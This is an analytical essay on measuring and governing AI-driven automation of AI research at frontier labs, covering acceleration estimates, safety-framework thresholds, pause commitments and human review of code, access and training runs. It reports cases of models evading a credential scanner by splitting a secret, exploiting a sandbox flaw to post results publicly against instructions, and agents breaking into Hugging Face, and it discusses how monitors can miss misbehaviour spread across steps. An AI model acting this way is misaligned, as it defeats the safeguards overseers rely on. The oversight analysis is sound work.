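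The percentage also depends on whether a company counts tasks or hours. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take one hour each while the other 74 take five hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours. Relying on written records may also overstate AI's share, because agents tend to leave a fuller record of their work than researchers who settle something in conversation.

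OpenAI looked at direction differently, by sorting the text its agents generate into stages of research. It used Epoch AI's list of stages, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analyzing, to communicating the results. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text.

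This is weak evidence that people still do the planning. The sentence "drop this approach and scale up the other one" might redirect a month of work, but it takes up far less text than a thousand lines of code. AI could therefore greatly influence research priorities even if planning were a tiny fraction of its output. It would be more useful to sample important decisions and record whether a person or an AI first proposed the option the company chose.

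### Research judgment

Anthropic's next-step test on its researchers' detours comes closest to measuring judgment directly. The best model's success rate on the 129 detours rose from 51% in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 64% in April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview). On the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

How often Claude would beat a researcher in ordinary work depends on how often researchers take a wrong turn. Combining the two results gives Claude a win rate of about 29% if researchers do so at one step in five, and 42% if they do so at half of all steps. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

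Anthropic included the second set of moments to check whether the Claude model that judged the answers was biased. A judge that simply preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both sets, so the 20% is some evidence against that bias. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because the judge knew how each session had ended and could have mistaken a lucky guess for good judgment.

The test also covers only single steps within an investigation that a person had chosen. In a harder test, agents would get a whole research question whose answer a team had found but not yet published, and that team would judge the result.

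Researchers may be overly critical when someone else answers their question differently. Even so, review by an expert who can reject the finished work is a stricter test than a classifier that checks whether a session went smoothly. A company could run such a test every few months on its own unpublished research.

### How much faster research is going

The simplest way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate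 how much AI helps them.

By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal Slack polls and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

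Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

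Output measures avoid some of these problems. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown a lot over that time, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

METR tried to measure progress itself in its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

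The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, explains the method behind indices of this kind. No single test can track AI for long, because early models fail it completely and later ones get nearly everything right. The method therefore combines many tests and uses the models that took more than one to work out how the tests compare. If model B beats model A on an easy test, and model C beats B on a hard one, all three can go on the same scale even though A never took the hard test. The method does not assume that progress follows any particular path, so the scores can show a change of pace.

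METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR settled on about twice the old pace, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

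Some of this uncertainty comes from the choice of baseline. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose a developer's scores rose by 10 points a year during that period and now rise by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If 13 points would have been more typical, the acceleration is only about 1.5 times. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work.

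METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times, far below the 12 times that employees reported. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

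The measured acceleration also depends on which models a company includes. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who rely on public releases could therefore notice an acceleration months late.

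Companies can also describe the same number in different ways. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically correct for 1.97, but most readers would have taken it to mean something quite different.

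METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the company's redactions to METR's assessment, arguing that details of what is driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to withhold the methods than to withhold the speed.

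### Building a panel of indicators

Each of these measures can mislead, so a board or regulator needs to consider several together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the effects of automation as well as its extent, including whether it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates.

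One of their indicators is the **capital share of research spending**, the part spent on things like computers instead of staff. If a developer spends $1 billion on each, the share is 50%. If its computing bill triples while its payroll stays the same, the share rises to 75%, which might mean that AI is replacing labor or that chips have become more expensive. A bidding war for star researchers would lower the share even as automation increased.

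**How researchers spend their time** is a more direct measure of the work. When researchers move from writing code to reviewing it, AI is doing enough of the coding to change their jobs. It would be more worrying if they later spent less time reviewing, unless the company could show that reviewers were still catching serious errors.

The third indicator is the number of **subversion incidents**, in which AI systems work against the people they are supposed to serve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a blog post about the paper, gives sabotage of safety experiments as an example. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information, lends the concern some support. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate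 outside their developer's control, but not to make them hard to shut down.

Incident counts are difficult to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions, but not every blocked decision is an attempt at subversion. The number could fall because agents are behaving better or hiding their behavior better, and it could rise because the monitor has improved. A count is therefore more useful alongside a regular test of how many staged attempts the monitor catches.

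A company can begin comparing its safety research with its other research by measuring how much compute each uses. Mint reports that during one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. These figures cover only one week, measure effort rather than results, and depend on what the company classifies as safety.

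A simple example shows how two sound indicators can disagree. Imagine two developers whose typical project took 100 days before they used AI, with 40 days for coding and 60 for everything else. Developer A hands all its coding to AI, which takes a tenth of the time, and changes nothing else. A project now takes 64 days. Developer B's researchers closely direct AI at every stage, and each stage takes half as long as before. Its projects take 50 days. A panel for the two companies might look like this, with invented figures for code, interventions, reviewing time and planted errors:

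| Indicator | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | 95% | 60% |
| Long tasks that agents finish without a person stepping in | 70% | 20% |
| Work that AI leads, weighted by the days it used to take | 40% | 0% |
| Speed of research compared with no AI | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI's work | 10% | 35% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 40% | 85% |

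Developer A looks far more automated, but Developer B is moving faster. A's staff miss most of the errors in work they have handed over to AI. B's staff still understand the work, but their board has less time to respond to it. A threshold based only on the share of work that AI leads would miss B, and one based only on speed might miss A.

A's modest speed-up could also increase abruptly. Coding now takes only four of its 64 days, so even instant coding would barely help. But if AI also learned to do the other 60 days of work ten times as fast, a project would take 10 days, and A's research would go from 1.6 times its original speed to 10 times. The speed indicator would give little warning. A better early sign would be agents starting to succeed, without help, at the kinds of work that take up those 60 days.

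## Setting the thresholds that call for action

A board could follow every indicator on such a panel and still not know when to act. A threshold for AI research automation needs four parts, set in advance: a measure, a value, someone who decides whether the measure has reached that value, and an action that follows. At a dam, for example, a gauge measures the water, a mark on the gauge shows the danger level, an engineer on duty confirms the reading, and then the gates open. If any part is missing, a company can cross the threshold without having to act. A threshold that leads to a pause also needs a condition for ending it. In its June essay, Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

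### What three developers have written down

Frontier developers set their thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. This section also covers the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
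|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and value | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than it used to be, or AI can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
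| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Action | Stronger security, monitoring and testing, reported publicly | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before wide use, including inside the company |

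A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead. Anyone applying the 2025 texts should check for later versions, because these documents change often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's Critical level has the clearest action in the table. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, so under the 2025 text the next level up would require it to stop. But a fivefold pace is late to stop. On the acceleration model's central calendar, the pace goes from five to ten times today's in about two months, so a company that waited for several months of fivefold progress could already be past tenfold. The superhuman researcher might trigger the halt earlier, if OpenAI recognized it in time.

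Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, so one assessor could apply it at 1.3 times the previous rate of progress and another only at three times.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic sets the threshold at double the baseline rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. For example, a developer that normally triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year multiplies its effective scale by 9 annually. At double the rate of progress, it would multiply its effective scale by 81. Doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough to reach this threshold.

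The baseline is stricter than it first appears. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose scores would normally rise by 10 points a year and once rose by 13 a year over three generations. The threshold is then 26 points a year, twice the faster rate, so a rise of 20 falls well short.

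It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing overall progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it level, the company would be below the threshold even though half of all progress depended on AI.

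This makes sense for catching the start of runaway acceleration, but it is a poor test of whether people can still oversee the research, because AI systems could be doing most of the work while the pace stayed the same. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

### How Anthropic came to meet it

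In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below two times. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic did not treat that model as having crossed the threshold. However, an estimate of at least 1.5 does not rule out two, so the figure alone could not show whether the model had crossed it.

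In early November, Anthropic told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold but might meet it soon. On November 10, it told them that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the card covers a single model, and the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

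It is sensible to count expected acceleration toward a threshold, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. But outsiders cannot check a decision based on expectations. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted.

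Even people with inside access disagreed about whether the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' wider assessment, thought by November that Anthropic had. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, so more argument about the same data would not have helped much to settle the disagreement.

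A better rule would state in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold, AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. A board could apply the same principle to the doubling test and act as soon as the company can no longer show that the result is below two. Given METR's interval, that rule would have required action whichever side was right.

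The weakest part of Anthropic's threshold is the action it triggers. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behavior and an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, it would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. Some of this work had begun by April, and none of it requires Anthropic to slow development. After meeting the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications," and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

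The decision also stays inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide how to act on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterward. Both bodies must approve in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway.

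### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of the policy required much stronger action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

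The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs.

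Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to build such a model. Neither of Anthropic's commitments applies, because it has no clear lead and cannot say that every competitor is well protected. It may therefore go ahead in the kind of race that gives both companies the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but any company can do that without a policy.

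Critics reply that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause and that readers reasonably took the commitment as unconditional. They argue that if the company had meant to pause only when others made equivalent promises, it could have written that in 2023.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause by one company achieves anything. In its June essay, Anthropic argued that a company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. That argument is persuasive if rivals are close and the danger comes from the whole industry, but less so if the danger is a fault in Anthropic's own most capable model, because a pause would give the company time to find it.

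The critics have the better case on credibility. The 2025 versions of the policy already included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic dropped the pledge about nine months before it announced that it had met the current threshold. A company that writes the threshold, judges the evidence and can amend the consequences can always remove a burdensome obligation before it applies. This matters particularly to governments because, as GovAI notes, these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

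### Crossing the line between assessments

Even a well-designed threshold fails if nobody is checking when the company crosses it. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can leave out events from the 30 days before publication.

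The following example uses invented numbers. A developer's progress is 1.5 times the baseline pace at its January assessment, and its threshold is twice the baseline pace. In the middle column, the pace grows by 5% every month. In the right-hand column, it grows by 5% in the first month, 10% in the second, 15% in the third, and so on.

| Months after the assessment | Pace with steady growth | Pace with accelerating growth |
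|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 (next assessment) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 (report published) | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The developer reaches the threshold just as the next assessment is due if growth is steady, but after three months if growth accelerates. In the accelerating case, by the time the report appears, the developer has made further progress that would have taken about 13 months at the baseline pace. The two cases look identical for the first month and differ only slightly in the second.

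As a partial remedy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analyzed. But the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so somebody has to keep checking between reports.

A developer can also set an alarm below the threshold, low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose the developer needs three months to put new protections in place and one month to report. With assessments every six months, up to ten months could pass between the pace crossing the alarm level and the protections being ready. At 5% growth a month, the alarm would have to be at about 1.2 times the baseline pace. With monthly assessments, the maximum delay falls to five months, and the alarm can be at about 1.6 times the baseline. Even then, the protections would arrive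 about two months late if growth accelerated as in the right-hand column, so there is reason to prefer actions that take days.

A board might therefore adopt a rule that if the monthly estimate passes 1.5, or the assessors cannot rule out two, a named committee of directors meets within a week and the company starts no new large training run until the committee has voted. This rule has all four parts, and the company can act on it without waiting for a six-month report.

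### A convention triggered by a panel of experts

In a note published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a panel of leading experts decide when an intelligence explosion has begun, guided by technical tests, AI investment and economic data. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month from that point and to hold an international convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings.

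MacAskill argues for a single starting point because acceleration is gradual and politicians find it easier to respond to an event than to a trend. The pause would also come when delegates could see more clearly what was happening and use better AI systems to help them deliberate. They could extend the pause if a month proved too short.

The proposal is stronger than the company frameworks on who decides and what happens next, because a panel rather than the developers makes the judgment and the pause has a fixed length. It is weaker on what to measure, and it sets no threshold value. MacAskill wants the panel to act when an explosion is clearly near, but before AI poses a serious risk of taking over or one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. There may be no such time, since the clearest evidence could arrive after the danger has begun.

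MacAskill himself raises the problem of late detection. If the explosion took only days or weeks, it would be well under way before delegates arrived, though he considers that speed very unlikely. He suggests that countries could agree beforehand to begin the pause as soon as the panel finds that AI has crossed the threshold. This would remove the delay in calling the convention, but the panel could still be late to detect the crossing. In the example above, if the panel relied on the developer's six-monthly figures, the pace would already be almost four times the baseline when the pause began.

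The panel would also face the kind of dispute that METR and Anthropic had in 2026, with much higher stakes. MacAskill does not specify who would appoint the experts, how they would vote or whether they could demand company data on unreleased models. A commenter on the proposal worried that a benchmark might lead the panel to declare an explosion when none was happening. A false alarm would mean losing a month of development, while missing a real explosion could mean losing the chance to negotiate at all, so it seems reasonable to let the panel act before it is certain. It could not do so often, because governments would soon stop complying.

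The plan's hardest test is a rival that refuses to pause. A pause ordered by the American government would bind all American developers, but not China. It would therefore address only part of the race that Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping its pledge. If China kept going, a one-month pause would cut a six-month American lead to five months and eliminate a three-week lead. MacAskill expects the lead to be longer than a month but accepts that the plan might fail if it is not.

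He also expects rivals to see more benefit in joining than in spending the month trying to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whether they do depends on how much influence they would have. In his plan the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He defends this as politically realistic, but it gives China less reason to stop. Each side would also need to confirm that the other had stopped, and Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. An inspection system would have to exist beforehand, because a month is not long enough to build one.

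MacAskill thinks American leaders might accept the plan because an intelligence explosion could threaten their own position, and because a joint pause would lower the risk of theft, supply cuts or a pre-emptive attack. They had not accepted it by November 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary global slowdown, but President Trump disagreed with it. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could apply pressure by forming a union whose members agree to stop work once AI crosses the threshold unless the United States holds the convention.

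## Keeping people in charge of research that AI systems carry out

A developer might cross a threshold once a year, but its AI agents propose code and request access all day. People stay in charge of the research mainly through five recurring decisions: which research to run, what access agents get, whose changes enter the codebase, whether a training run may start, and whether staff may use the resulting successor inside the company. A developer has four basic options for each decision. A person can approve every case, people can check a sample, another AI system can review the work, or automatic limits can apply without anyone deciding at the time. Code review is the place to start because reviewers are already running out of time.

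### Code review

Human review delays code at Anthropic, and other companies probably face the same problem. Anthropic points out that GitHub, where people build most of the world's software, received about one billion code updates in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly code review could fill a team's working hours. Ten engineers each used to add 500 lines of code a week, and a careful reviewer reads 250 lines an hour, so review took the team 20 hours a week, or two hours each. Anthropic's typical engineer now adds eight times as much code as in 2024. With the same increase, this team would add 40,000 lines a week and need 160 hours to read them, or 16 hours each. At 20 times the old output, reading would fill the team's 400-hour week.

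Suppose the team can spare only 40 hours. The 40,000 lines arrive as 400 changes of 100 lines, eight of which contain a serious fault. A person who reads a faulty change notices the fault 70% of the time. The AI reviewer catches a third of the faults, the same share of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught. The table also assumes that people and the AI miss faults independently.

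| Who reads the changes | Reviewer hours a week | Faults caught, out of 8 | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all of them | 160 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| People read a random quarter | 40 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| AI reads all of them | 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| AI reads all, people read a random quarter | 40 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| AI reads all, people read the riskiest quarter, which contains half the faults | 40 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

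Human review of everything still catches the most problems, but it costs four times as much as the mixed arrangements. AI review alone beats human review of a sample on these numbers, but the one-third figure may not hold for other code. It comes from bugs in skilled engineers' code that had already escaped the checks of the time, so the AI reviewer might do better on ordinary mistakes. It might do worse on Claude's own code, because a model that overlooked a problem while writing may overlook it again while reading.

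The same doubt applies to adding more AI reviewers. If each independently catches a third of the faults, two together catch 56% and three catch 70%, but if they all have the same blind spots, three catch no more than one would alone.

Random sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake once a week, a team that reads a quarter of the changes has a 17.5% chance of catching it in any one week, but about an 85% chance of catching it within ten weeks. If the agent makes a disastrous change only once, the team's chance of catching it stays at 17.5%.

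Sampling does even worse when the harm is spread over several changes that each look innocent. If a reviewer has to see three particular changes to understand the problem, a random quarter of the changes will include all three less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. A scanner blocked a model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran. OpenAI concluded that monitors have to judge the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

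Reviewing the riskiest work first helps, provided people know which work that is. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity evaluation.

A sensible arrangement would therefore have AI review every change and require a person to approve any change to the code that trains, grades or monitors models. People would also review a random sample of the other changes, including ones the AI reviewer had passed, to learn what it misses. Automatic tests and a limit on the size of each change would keep the amount people have to review manageable.

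### Letting AI check AI

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the performance gap against 23% for two people. The percentages come from a simple formula:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak supervisor scored 60% on its own (the floor) and the strong model scored 80% after training on correct answers (the ceiling), the two people would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to just over 79%. The agents worked far longer, for 800 hours in total against roughly 80 for two people working an ordinary week. But each agent's hour cost only around $22.50 in computing, for a total of about $18,000.

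This is good evidence for using AI to search for better supervision methods, but much weaker evidence for letting AI systems approve one another's work. People could score the agents' ideas reliably because they had the correct answers, and nobody will have those when a successor does work that people cannot check. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a company that adopted the agents' method because of the 97% might have been badly disappointed.

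Some safety research is harder to hand over than this. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work is easiest to evaluate when success means making a number go up. Experimental safety research is harder to evaluate, and conceptual research is harder still, because often people can check it only by thinking about it. The essay's outlook is still fairly hopeful, since automated experimental work could improve the methods people use to check everything else. A company would start with the work it can verify and use the results to verify more.

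Debate is one proposed method. One AI system argues for an answer, another attacks it and a judge picks the winner, so a system that lies risks having its opponent expose it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what a developer would have to show before relying on an agent trained this way:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate makes it mostly honest.
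3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The second claim looks the most doubtful, since a system might also win by being persuasive. The fourth limits where a company could use the method. A missed bug in a charting script does little damage, whereas wrongly approving a training run could affect every later model.

For now, AI reviewers also share some weaknesses with the systems they would review. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days. A reasonable rule is to let an AI checker replace a person only where the company regularly measures what the checker misses, by testing it on cases whose answers people already know.

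### Choosing research and granting access

Choosing research directions involves relatively few decisions, each with large consequences, so human approval takes little time. People are also still better at making these decisions than AI systems. But Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and projects with Claude's help than the company can pursue. AI could do the first round of sorting through them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

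The drawback is that people could end up choosing only among the options that an AI system presented. A research lead can guard against this by regularly reading a few ideas that the system ranked low.

There are too many individual experiments for people to approve each one. An automatic spending limit suits them better, as long as it also caps the total across all agents. If each agent may spend $1,000 without asking, 5,000 agents can spend $5 million on something that nobody would have approved as a single project.

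Individual human approval fails fastest for decisions about access. Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on one platform in August. If each agent asked for access once a day and a person took one minute to decide on each request, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. Those people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

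It makes more sense for people to set rules for whole classes of work and for software to enforce them. OpenAI requires its strictest security for work involving Astra or cybersecurity models, whatever the task. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the gaps. Under such rules, a person would need to approve only exceptions, such as an agent that needs access to another team's data.

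These limits have to be technical, because agents can receive conflicting instructions. In one internal test, OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, and it followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

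### Approving a training run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

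The proposed approval process relies heavily on disagreement. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, judges the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

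A safety case under these guidelines covers how the model learns to behave, how the company contains it and how the company monitors it. In simplified form, it might include claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Automated and manual review of the training tasks; lessons from earlier runs | Agents score well on a task by exploiting a flaw in it |
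| Agents cannot reach the internet | Repeated attempts by strong models to break out | Someone finds a new vulnerability or changes a network setting |
| Monitors will catch serious misbehavior in time | Share of staged attempts caught; staff response times | The model's reasoning becomes harder to read, or alerts go unanswered |

The last column matters most after the run has started. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI's guidelines call for immediately starting a plan to pause every affected run. Such problems could turn up often. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system about three weeks after the company resumed frontier training.

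Automatic limits are useful because a run continues at night and on weekends. Under the guidelines, a run pauses by itself if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This helps when an employee is absent, but not when the employee has learned to dismiss alerts.

Reviewers may also have to dismiss many false alarms. Suppose a run produces a million transcripts, ten of which contain serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is worth the interruption. OpenAI wants monitors that miss very little, which usually means accepting more false alarms, so it also needs enough people to investigate the alerts.

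The kind of argument in a safety case also has to change as AI systems improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it are strong enough, it can be trusted even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability fails once a system is capable enough. OpenAI now relies mainly on controls during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and gives more weight to trustworthiness as the model gains wider access. Relying on AI advisers would bring back the problem of AI checking AI, since people would first have to establish that the advisers were credible.

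In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list but doubts that completing all of it would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes as well, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management. That seems right. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a bad run, together they would stop it 87.5% of the time. In practice, leaders read the same documents and face the same deadline, so the true figure is probably lower. The blogger also wants a model's attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, which would warn the company before an attempt succeeds.

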